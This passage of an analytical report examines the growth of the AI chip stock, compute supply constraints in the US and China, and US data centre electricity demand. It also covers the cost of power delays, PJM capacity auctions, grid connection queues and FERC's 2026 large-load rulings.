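Chips stay in use for years, so the stock of chips can grow at a different rate from sales. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of those were sold that year. The table projects the stock if sales grow 2.5-fold a year and if they stay at their 2025 level. Neither projection subtracts retired chips.

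| Year | Sales at 2.5-fold growth (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at year end | Stock growth | Stock if sales stay flat | Stock growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0-fold | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold | 33 | 1.7-fold |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6-fold | 47 | 1.4-fold |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5-fold | 60 | 1.3-fold |

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock of compute will gradually slow towards that rate. The world's compute will therefore probably grow 2.7-fold in 2026, slightly less than the tripling Epoch AI expected in May. Even if sales stopped growing, the stock would triple by the end of 2028. Retiring old chips would hardly change this, because all the AI chips sold before 2024 would make up only about 3% of the stock at the end of 2026.

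Chips also take time to go into service. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. Nvidia can record a sale when it delivers to a server maker, well before a cloud company receives the machine, so the true delay is hard to pin down. If the stock grows by a factor G each year and the delay is L years, then

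chips running = chips sold / G^L

If the delay between selling chips and running them stays constant, the running stock is smaller than the stock sold but grows just as fast. A lengthening delay slows that growth, and a shortening delay speeds it up. Suppose the stock sold triples in a year. If the delay lengthens from one quarter to two, perhaps because buildings are waiting for electricity, the running stock grows only 2.3-fold. If the delay shortens from two quarters to one, the running stock grows almost fourfold.

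The delay between the sale of chips and their use could help show whether power or chips are holding AI back. If power were the main limit, chips would pile up in warehouses and the gap between chips sold and chips running would widen. If chips were the main limit, operators would install each delivery as soon as it arrived. CoreWeave's shorter installation times and TSMC's reports from American building sites fit a chip shortage better, though they cover only some of the buyers.

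### How much room the largest developers have left

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the compute running at the end of 2025. He then asked how long they could keep increasing that share. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, their share rises by a third each year and doubles in

ln(2) / ln(4/3) = 2.4 years

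Starting from 20%, they would have about 80% in less than five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's total, which depends on the output of chip factories.

Supply would tighten earlier than you would expect from these shares, because developers have to get most of their extra compute from new chips. At these growth rates, their share of each year's new chips is one and a half times their share of the total stock.

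| Years from the start | Share of running compute | Share of new chips needed over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 53% |
| 3 | 47% | 71% |
| 4 | 63% | 95% |

By the fifth year, the two companies would need nearly every AI chip made. Google, Meta and Microsoft are unlikely to stop buying chips for themselves, so growth would have to slow well before then. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the limit comes sooner. The two companies' share would then double in about 18 months, and they would need 40% of all new chips in the first year.

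Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, which suggests that both companies' compute was still growing fast in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, because newer chips do more per dollar but rental prices rose during the year.

OpenAI and Anthropic can also increase the supply by ordering chips of their own and paying suppliers to expand. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms plan to provide more than 20 GW for the two companies by the end of 2028. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. Adding 20 GW would multiply their combined power about sevenfold in three years, or 1.9-fold a year. With chips 40% more efficient each year, the companies' computing power would grow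 about 2.7-fold a year from this source alone. That is close to the world's rate, so fourfold annual growth would require much more supply from Nvidia and others.

Custom chips also need wafers, memory and packaging. Until new plants open, an order from Broadcom can displace one from Nvidia at TSMC without increasing total output. You calculates that sustaining fourfold growth after the room runs out would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this is possible only if AI speeds up the whole economy.

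He does not expect AI progress to stop at that point. The stock would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, chips would keep improving, and developers could train new models on the compute they had.

### China's electricity and its lack of chips

China has the opposite problem from Northern Virginia. It is building power plants quickly, but American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how the construction boom could help China narrow the gap with the United States.

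As a result, one of the largest AI data centres in China has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The site, in Inner Mongolia, belongs to Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate each building's power from the type, size and number of its cooling units, then worked out which chips Huawei would have been selling about four months before the building opened.

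The site's chips use about 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's computing equipment at 170 MW, which works out to about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 830 for the GB200. With GB200s, the same 170 MW would support about 205,000 H100-equivalents.

China can supply the extra electricity more easily than the extra chips. To match Colossus 2, Huawei would need about 2.4 GW and 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips, the type that fills most of the Horinger site. It had sold only 907,000 of them in total by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output of AI chips will equal about 880,000 H100s, which is less computing power than Colossus 2 has. At the Horinger site's efficiency, Huawei's 2026 output would draw about 1.9 GW, the same as OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

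Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia's total output is roughly 25 times Huawei's. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each is far less powerful. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC can with its 3-nanometre process, because export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China.

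Memory limits the number of chips even more tightly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and that only 16% of them will use HBM made in China.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM from a Samsung stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
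| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Huawei has adapted its designs to the shortage. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, so Huawei designed it to process prompts and saves the scarce HBM for chips that generate answers. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile of foreign memory will run out in 2026, so the next increase in chip output will have to depend mainly on Chinese memory makers.

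Those makers are expanding fast, but more memory won't close the gap by itself. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two for 2028 gives

11 × 9 = 99

If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would still be about 1% of Nvidia's. By then, each chip's weaker performance would matter almost as much as the supply of memory.

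Higher prices don't solve this problem, because governments are blocking the trade. The United States licensed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in 2026, and Chinese customers placed orders, but none had shipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. American rules required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Huawei can't fill the gap. It shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded what it could make, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

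China's chip shortage comes largely from export controls, so its experience is a poor guide to whether electricity will limit AI elsewhere. It does show that spare electricity is of little use without chips to run on it. If the H200s were allowed into China, companies there could probably have them running within months, whereas a developer in Northern Virginia might wait years to connect the same chips to the grid.

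## Whether enough generating capacity can be built in time

American developers can buy chips that Chinese companies can't, but many have to wait for electricity. The main forecasts of how much new generation they will need in the United States by 2030 differ by about a factor of two.

### What the projections count

The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres worldwide will use 465 TWh in 2030, allowing for shortages of chips and electrical equipment. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports on a newer IEA study from November. The doubling is consistent with the tripling the IEA projected before if it starts from 2026 and electricity use has grown another 50% this year.

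EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) bases low, medium and high scenarios on the data centres running, under construction or announced in each state. In these scenarios, data centres use 9% to 17% of American electricity in 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. The outcome depends heavily on how many of the announced sites go ahead. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute tracks more than 350 projects of over 100 MW and expects developers to build half of such proposals.

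Ostrovsky of Epoch AI writes that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if growth continues. Capacity was about 15 GW at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow 46% a year to reach 100 GW in five years. That is slower than the recent trend, in which data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled every year. If capacity doubled every year, it would reach 480 GW over the same period.

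Several other forecasts cover all American data centres. Berkeley Lab estimated in June that they will use 9.5% to 15% of the country's electricity, with a central figure of 11.8% (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). The research firm BloombergNEF expects around 12% (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW*). S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts 728 TWh, while the consulting firm Bain forecasts 409 TWh.

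The table shows these figures converted to average power, on the assumption that total American electricity use grows 2% a year, to about 4,600 TWh in 2030, and that AI sites draw 71% of their capacity on average.

| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | Published figure | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | AI-focused data centres, world | 465 TWh | 53 GW |
| Epoch AI's trend | AI data centres, US | 100 GW of capacity | about 70 GW |
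| EPRI | All data centres, US | 9% to 17% of electricity | 47 to 89 GW |
| Berkeley Lab | All data centres, US | 9.5% to 15% of electricity | 50 to 79 GW |
| BloombergNEF | All data centres, US | about 12% of electricity | 63 GW |
| S&P Global | All data centres, US | 728 TWh | 83 GW |
| Bain | All data centres, US | 409 TWh | 47 GW |

Epoch AI's trend implies that AI in the United States alone would use more power than the IEA expects AI-focused sites to use worldwide. The 100 GW figure is therefore better read as a high case than as a central forecast.

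The forecasters also disagree about how much electricity data centres use now. S&P Global puts American data centres' consumption at 366 TWh in 2025, nearly 9% of the country's electricity and about twice the share that EPRI and Berkeley Lab give. S&P Global and Bain both expect use to double by 2030, so the large gap between their forecasts comes almost entirely from their starting points. *Powering AI*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, calls the path of demand to 2030 "relatively certain", which is hard to reconcile with this disagreement about current use.

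Most of the recent forecast revisions have been upward. EPRI's range is 60% higher than its previous one, and BloombergNEF raised its forecast from 106 GW to 194 GW. Forecasters may be counting more speculative announcements, but the power that utilities supplied has also exceeded expectations. In October 2025, S&P Global (2025) expected grid supply to hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining data centres to reach 61.8 GW that year. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts the actual figure at about 64.4 GW.

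### The claim that demand is ten times supply

In November 2026, TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reported a much more alarming figure, with data centres' demand for power at ten times current capacity. Taken literally, that would put demand at about 640 GW, or about half the combined capacity of all US power plants.

The figure appears to come from Howden, an insurance broker. *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold* (Lisay, 2026), published the same day, describes Howden's finding as demand outpacing the grid's growth. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) gives the growth rates behind that finding, which since 2000 have averaged 19% a year for power to data centres and 2% for the grid's capacity. TechRadar presented Howden's comparison of growth rates as a comparison of amounts.

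Data centres took about 5% of American grid capacity in 2025, or 66 GW out of 1,318 GW, so 19% growth in their demand is about 12.5 GW a year. Growth of 2% on the whole grid is about 26 GW, twice as much. Even at the slower pace since 2010, the grid has added 11 or 12 GW a year. That rules out a tenfold gap between growth in demand and growth in supply, but supply may still fall short, because other customers need some of the new capacity and much of what was added recently is solar.

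The 19% annual growth rate is also hard to reconcile with the historical record. Over 25 years it would multiply data centres' power use 77-fold, yet their electricity use barely grew for most of the 2010s. Howden may be counting capacity instead of consumption, or a narrower group of sites.

Howden also calculated how much power data centres would have to find off the grid to keep their share of its capacity at 5%. If their demand grows 19% a year and the grid 2%, the grid's contribution after five years falls to

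(1.02 / 1.19)^5 = 46%

The other 54% would have to come from off-grid sources, close to Howden's figure of up to 58%, or roughly 110 GW. Howden considers that much off-grid power unlikely. Its figures imply total data centre demand of about 190 GW in 2030, a quarter more than the 152 GW in the latest forecast from S&P Global (2026).

### New supply against new demand

S&P Global's forecast starts from 62 GW in March 2026, so American data centres would add about 19 GW a year. Under Epoch AI's trend, AI alone would add 17 GW. Based on the earlier figures for solar installation and turbine deliveries, the United States can expect new plants to add 16 to 19 GW a year of capacity that planners can count on at peak demand. Data centres would take all of it, leaving nothing for other customers or for replacing old plants.

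The existing grid also has some room, because most power plants run below full output for most of the year. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* finds about 70 GW of spare generating capacity across the country even in the most strained hours. S&P Global expects the surplus to stay near that level for the next few years, after accounting for new plants, retirements and growth in other customers' demand. Developers have requested about 85 GW for new data centres by 2030. If all of these were built and ran at full power, the country would be about 15 GW short. If their demand reached only half the requested amount, as in Texas, they would need about 43 GW, well within the surplus.

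CSIS, by contrast, found effectively no spare capacity in 2025. The two probably treat reserves, or solar and wind, differently. Projections from the operators of the largest American grids are closer to CSIS's finding, showing a shortfall of dozens of gigawatts within ten years, according to S&P Global's *CERAWEEK* (2026). In a high-demand scenario from the Rhodium Group, a research firm, order backlogs, queues and permits keep substantial new generation from coming online, so the country would have to run its existing plants harder.

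Demand is also spread unevenly across the country, which national totals don't show. EPRI expects data centres to use 41% to 59% of Virginia's electricity by 2030, up from about a quarter, and more than 20% of the electricity in seven other states, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Spare capacity in another region helps Virginia only if power lines can carry the electricity there.

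### Ways to get power sooner

A large gas plant is the usual way to supply steady power on this scale, but buyers who order one now may not get it before 2030. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers have quoted waits of four to seven years for turbines, depending on the model. Connecting to the grid can take just as long. The Dutch bank Rabobank estimates that a connection takes three to seven years, while building the data centre takes one to two.

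Smaller gas generators are the fastest proven alternative. xAI used them to bring a 140 MW data centre online in Memphis in 122 days. This is harder to repeat on a national scale, because adding 17 GW a year would take about 120 such projects annually. The stock of rental turbines is limited, and generators on this scale also need air permits.

Many developers have announced on-site gas plants, but far fewer have built them. The IEA used satellite images to track these projects, most of them in the United States, and found that many were still at an early stage. It blames technical and financial hurdles, one of which is that gas generators cannot easily follow the sudden swings in an AI site's demand. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that such swings are making batteries, generators and cooling systems fail or wear out. Because batteries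 can smooth the swings, the IEA calls on-site storage a critical technology for the next generation of AI data centres. However, batteries add to the cost and can also wear out.

On-site plants also use scarce turbines less efficiently than the grid does, because each site needs its own reserve. That reserve adds 30% to 70% to the capacity needed, so serving 17 GW of new load a year entirely from isolated gas plants would take 22 to 29 GW of generators. The American share of GE Vernova's and Siemens' planned output is about 14 GW a year.

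Fuel cells avoid the turbine queue. They turn gas into electricity without burning it, and they arrive as factory-built units. Bloom Energy, the leading American maker, promised in 2025 to power an entire Oracle data centre within 90 days. But at the time it planned to be making only 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, about a ninth of what data centres would need each year.

Newkirk and colleagues estimate that solar panels with batteries can be ready in about two years. They need neither turbines nor a grid connection. Their cost depends less on a site's average sunshine than on its longest cloudy spell, because the batteries have to last through it. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but off-grid solar power costs 21 cents a kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one.

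Solar also takes a lot of land, about 4.2 acres per megawatt of panels. If a 1 GW data centre needed 4 GW of panels to run through the night and bad weather, the panels would cover about 17,000 acres, or 26 square miles. That much land would be easier to find in West Texas than near Washington.

Nuclear plants provide steady output, but they can add little capacity soon. The owners of three closed American reactors, Palisades in Michigan, Crane in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa, have moved to restart them. Together they have a capacity of about 2.2 GW, and few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. By the time of the IEA's 2026 report, data centre operators had signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small modular reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. These agreements help reactor companies raise money, but they bind the buyers only if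 the projects meet their terms. Newkirk and colleagues cite doubts in earlier work about whether the supply chains for such reactors will mature in time for near-term AI demand.

| Option | Time to first power | Cost per kilowatt-hour | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas plant | 4 to 7 years for the turbine | about 10 to 15 cents | Turbine backlog |
| Small gas turbines | months if rented, 18 to 24 months if new | 25 to 30 cents at 10 to 20 MW | Few spare units, wear from load swings |
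| Fuel cells | about 3 months for early orders | varies with the gas price | Factory output |
| Solar with batteries | about 2 years | 27 cents in West Texas, more in cloudy places | Land and long cloudy spells |
| Restarted reactors | about 3 years | set by private contracts | Very few suitable reactors |
| Small modular reactors | probably the 2030s | not yet established | No mature supply chain |

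The gas and solar costs come from Newkirk and colleagues. Their gas costs assume a site in eastern Colorado with a fairly high gas price, and include backup diesel generators.

Developers plan to rely heavily on gas. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that renewables have played an "extremely limited role" in on-site power because they take more land and can't run on demand. Many of the gas plants are meant to supply power only until the data centres are connected to the grid, but BloombergNEF warns that owners may find it profitable to keep running them. Spending on generating equipment for American data centres could rise from $2.6 billion in 2025 to $65 billion by 2030, according to a Wood Mackenzie forecast in Energy Connects' *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion*.

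### What a delay costs

Most of the quick options cost several times as much as grid power. Newkirk and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, calculated when the extra speed is worth the price. They modelled a site with 100,000 H100 chips, which needs up to 131 MW, at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. At each location, they compared a grid connection with three off-grid systems: a gas plant with diesel backup, solar panels and batteries on ordinary alternating current (AC), and the same solar equipment on direct current (DC).

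The model calculates the site's electricity use hour by hour, from measured AI training loads and the local climate. It then searches for the cheapest version of each off-grid system that could keep the chips running at least 99% of the time. Solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so the DC version needs fewer conversions. It was 18% cheaper than the AC version on average, saving about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

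Newkirk and colleagues then added the value of the computing lost while the chips wait for power:

speed-adjusted cost = (cost of building and running the power system + value of lost computing) / electricity delivered

Both parts are totals over the life of the project, discounted at 7% a year. An hour of lost computing on one chip counts as $2.40, the market rent of an H100. In the model, solar takes 24 months to start up, gas about 48 months and grid power two and a half to five years, depending on the state.

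The case for paying more follows from a few multiplications. A year's delay for the whole site costs

100,000 chips × $2.40 × 8,760 hours = $2.1 billion

or about $175 million a month. The site draws roughly 100 MW on average, including cooling, so it uses about 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. Solar power in West Texas, at 27 cents a kilowatt-hour, would cost about $237 million a year. Grid power at 6 cents would cost $53 million. The buyer pays $184 million a year extra for solar, about what it loses in a single month of waiting.

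Over 25 years, that premium has a present value of about $2.1 billion at a 7% discount rate, the same as the cost of leaving the chips idle for one year. The two options therefore cost about the same if solar is ready a year before the grid connection, and solar saves the buyer roughly $4 billion if it is ready three years before. xAI's site was about the same size as the one in the study, so each month it saved was worth nearly $200 million at $2.40 per chip per hour.

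When the cost of lost computing was included, DC solar was the cheapest option at 85% of locations, although the grid usually had the lowest energy cost. The grid remained the cheapest option overall where electricity was cheap and connections were quick, as in Georgia and East Texas, where industrial rates are below 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and waits are three years. Gas became much more competitive when the researchers assumed it could be built a year faster.

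| Time to build the gas plant | Locations where solar is cheapest | Gas | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 85% | almost none | 15% |
| 36 months | 56% | 35% | 9% |

The finding that delay costs more than energy is better supported than the finding that solar is the best answer. The model leaves out the quickest forms of gas power, which are piston engines, fuel cells and rented generators that can start within months. It also assumes that developers can get land without delay and can buy DC equipment, some of which doesn't yet exist at scale. Its waiting times for grid connections are those of power plants, which may differ from those of large customers. These gaps help to explain why developers choose gas even though solar comes out best in the model. However, the model also leaves out the new substations and power lines that a large grid customer can require, so grid power probably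 costs more than it assumes.

Counting the full rent as a loss also overstates the cost of delay for some buyers. A company whose chips already sit in a finished building does lose the full rent, but one that can still postpone its chip order loses only the profit it would have made. At the median location, solar and the grid cost the same when an hour on a chip is worth $1.61, so valuing the hour a third lower would be enough to make the grid cheaper in about half the country.

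A leading AI developer could lose more than the rent, since customers may leave if its model is late. Newer chips also increase the loss because they earn more rent for each kilowatt-hour that they and their share of the server use. An H100 rented at $2.40 an hour earns about $1.66 per kilowatt-hour, while a B200 at April's price of $4.95 an hour earned about $2.37. Both figures are several times the price of even expensive power.

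### PJM's capacity auctions

Existing customers share the cost when data centres join a grid that is short of power plants. The clearest case is PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes Northern Virginia. It pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest. For each future year, it forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and holds an auction for that much capacity. Every plant that wins gets the same price, so a higher forecast can raise payments to plants that would have been running anyway.

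These payments rose from $2.2 billion in 2023 to $14.7 billion in 2024 and $16.1 billion in the summer auction of 2025, according to the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group that cites Canary Media. A sevenfold rise in two years should eventually attract new plants, but it can't do so quickly because turbines take four years or more to arrive.

In December 2025, PJM's capacity auction for the year starting in June 2027 fell about 6.6 GW short of its target. This was a shortage in the strict sense, because the price had already reached the maximum that the rules allow, about $333 per megawatt per day.

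Data centre owners could have paid far more than the auction's maximum price, which was equivalent to $122 million a year for a gigawatt, or between 1% and 2% of the yearly cost of a 1 GW AI site. A higher price might have kept some old plants open or led more customers to cut their use at peak times. But the auction took place only 18 months before the capacity was due, which was too late to order and build a large gas plant.

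Missing the target doesn't mean that PJM will have blackouts in 2027. The 6.6 GW shortfall was about 4% of what it set out to buy, and the target includes a reserve for rare emergencies. But PJM now has less reserve, and more data centres are coming. ITPro's *US data center power demand forecast to hit 106GW by 2035* reports an earlier BloombergNEF forecast that PJM's data centres would reach 31 GW by 2030, against 28.7 GW of new generation. The 31 GW overstates new demand because it includes data centres that are already running, while the 28.7 GW may overstate usable supply because PJM can count on only part of any new solar or wind capacity at peak.

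### Whether data centres or forecasts raised PJM's prices

Wholesale power prices in the PJM region rose 76% in the year to early 2026. PJM's independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres. On that estimate, prices would still have risen by at least 57% without them.

Ostrovsky reports that some industry observers blame PJM's forecasts more than the electricity that data centres actually use. PJM buys capacity based on predicted demand, so customers start paying for a data centre before it opens, and they pay even if it never does. The objection has some force, because a forecast only 4% or 5% too high would have been enough to create the 2025 shortfall, and utilities' forecasts have often been wrong by much more than that.

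Texas's grid, unlike PJM's, has no capacity auction and pays generators mainly for the electricity they deliver, so forecasts have less effect on prices. Data centres there are growing quickly, and S&P Global expects their demand to rise 36% in 2026, to 13.5 GW. Yet electricity prices in Texas rose in line with the national average, and much less than in PJM's region.

The comparison supports the objection but doesn't prove it. Developers can also add power plants more easily in Texas than in PJM, so new supply may have held prices down there. A statewide average can also hide local increases. Arshad cites a study in which Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices around Dallas and Fort Worth by almost 17% in 2025.

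Even if the forecasts are to blame, data centres are still partly responsible, because the requests their developers file are a large part of what PJM is forecasting. Waiting for proof of demand avoids paying for unneeded plants, but new capacity will arrive years late if the demand is real. PJM's customers are paying to reduce that risk, and so far most of the money has gone to power plants that already existed.

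## Grid connection queues and data centres that can cut their load

New power plants could ease PJM's shortage, but they have to wait for a grid connection, as do the data centres they would serve. Mughees and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, American developers were seeking connections for 1,312 GW of power plants and 749 GW of storage, together more than one and a half times the country's installed capacity. Developers will never build most of it. Works in Progress reports that they have withdrawn 72% of the requests filed since 2000. It argues that slow connections, rather than a lack of energy, hold back American data centres.

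### How a power plant gets connected

The process is similar on every large American grid.

1. The developer applies to the grid operator, giving the plant's size and location, and usually pays a deposit.
2. Engineers add the plant to a computer model of the grid at peak demand. Electricity spreads over every available path, so a new plant can overload a line far away. The engineers list the upgrades needed to prevent this and estimate the cost.
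3. The developer decides whether to go on. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage.
4. The engineers design the physical connection and price that too.
5. If the developer accepts, it signs an agreement, and the utility starts building the upgrades.

The median wait has grown since 2005 from under 20 months to 55, and much of it comes before construction. Developers who signed connection agreements in 2023 had waited a median of 34 months to do so. The two medians cover different projects, but they suggest that studies and decisions take up about three-fifths of the wait.

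Engineers also have to repeat some studies when projects withdraw. Their model for each new project includes the upgrades that earlier projects have agreed to pay for. If an earlier project drops out, those upgrades may never be built, and the later studies may be wrong. If each project independently has a 72% chance of withdrawing, a plant with three projects ahead of it has a 98% chance (1 − 0.28³) that at least one will leave. In one extreme case, a new study raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the wind farm had begun operating.

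Grid operators now study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal matters less and several projects share the cost of a large upgrade. But a developer who misses one group has to wait for the next. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project to PJM’s interconnection study* that the nuclear company Oklo expected the wait to delay its 750 MW project in Virginia by at least 18 months.

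PJM has also created a fast track for up to ten large new or expanded power plants a year, according to Troutman Energy Report. Works in Progress proposes that developers bid for these places instead, because they know more than the grid operator about their projects' chances of success. An auction would bring the most valuable projects forward, but it wouldn't make transmission lines quicker to build.

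The delays also raise the price of power. Works in Progress estimates that PJM's $14.7 billion capacity auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects waiting in its queue had been running.

### How a large consumer gets connected

A data centre developer usually applies to the local utility under state rules, stating how much power it wants and when. The utility checks whether its lines, transformers and substations could serve the site at peak demand, and the regional grid operator may check the effect on the wider network. The utility then prices the upgrades, the developer signs a contract and construction begins. Sites that need a new transmission line wait longest.

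According to Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, most grid operators' rules treat the sudden demand from a new data centre the same way as ordinary, gradual growth. Utilities now have far more requests than those rules were designed to handle. In Texas, data centres seeking a connection in October 2025 would have used 143.5 GW, compared with the grid's record demand of 85.9 GW, though many requests were duplicates or speculative.

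Delays in connecting power plants can also hold up data centres. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in 17 states from northern Texas to Montana, requires its customers to have enough generation to meet their load. That generation often needs network upgrades that take years, Utility Dive reports.

### Why a region with spare power can turn a site away

Spare electricity helps a new data centre only if the lines can deliver it in every hour, including the most strained ones.

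Suppose a city imports power over two lines that can each carry 1,500 MW, from an area with 5,000 MW to spare. Engineers have to plan for the loss of either line, so they count on only 1,500 MW. If the city already imports 1,400 MW at its peak, they can guarantee a new data centre just 100 MW. In an ordinary hour, when the city imports 900 MW, the data centre could draw 600 MW.

xAI's data centre in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, and the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines while it waited for a larger connection.

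Mughees and colleagues point out that besides power lines, a site needs transformers and a local grid strong enough to keep its voltage steady.

Full power lines also cost existing customers money, because grid operators have to run expensive local plants while cheaper ones elsewhere sit idle. Congestion and similar inefficiencies added $11.5 billion to American power costs in 2023, 45% more than the year before.

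### What federal regulators decided in 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the interstate transmission network, while the states regulate sales to final customers. States also traditionally oversaw the connection of factories and data centres. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting customers above 20 MW. According to FERC's summary of the proceeding, one question was whether customers who agreed to cut their power use could have their connection studies finished within 60 days.

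On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered each of the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify its existing rules or change them, rather than issuing the single national rule that many people expected. Those operators serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand, but not most of Texas, which has its own grid outside FERC's control. Wilson and Li think separate orders will stand up better to legal challenges from the states.

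FERC defined a large load as a new customer of at least 50 MW on the high-voltage network. It encouraged the grid operators to adopt:

- studies that take 60 to 90 days
- financial commitments that grow as a project advances, to discourage speculative requests
- minimum payments towards upgrades, even if the customer uses less power than planned
- temporary service for sites that are waiting for upgrades
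- joint studies of large customers and the power plants built to serve them.

FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to fix the problems, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM wants to study large customers and power plants in a single one-year review. That is longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind for large customers, but shorter than the 34 months power plants have typically needed to reach an agreement. FERC still has to rule on the proposals, and any construction would come after the review. Wilson and Li expected the orders to shorten the queues in the long term but to have little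 immediate effect on data centres.

### Earlier connection in exchange for cuts

A site can connect before the grid upgrades it needs are ready if it accepts that the grid operator may cut its supply. Engineers call this non-firm service, while firm service guarantees power even at peak times.

FERC approved SPP's non-firm transmission service for large customers in June 2026. Data centres can use it for up to seven years while they wait for network upgrades or new power plants. SPP can cut their supply in an emergency or when its lines are full. SPP also offers a 90-day study for power plants that will serve large customers, according to Certrec's *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service*.

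Texas already connects power plants on a non-firm basis by default, which is a large part of why they get through its queue faster than plants anywhere else in the country. Plants in other regions can choose non-firm service, but developers request firm service for 87% of capacity because non-firm plants can't earn payments for being available at peak times. Data centres have more reason to accept non-firm service because delay is very expensive for them.

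PJM tried to make such cuts compulsory. Under its plan, a new data centre of 50 MW or more that didn't bring its own new generating capacity would have been among the first to lose power in a shortage, starting in June 2027. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. It found that PJM was intruding on the states' authority over retail customers and might be discriminating among those customers, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. The investment newsletter writer Gayed (2026) reports in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* that PJM kept only its definition of a large load and a register of such loads.

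FERC also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, RTO Insider reports. The monitor had wanted a stricter rule that would make large customers wait until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them.

FERC has allowed a narrower form of early connection at PJM. In December 2025 it told PJM to create new services for data centres that connect beside a power plant. One gives a site interruptible power from the grid until its upgrades are complete, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. In June 2026 FERC was still requiring changes to the terms.

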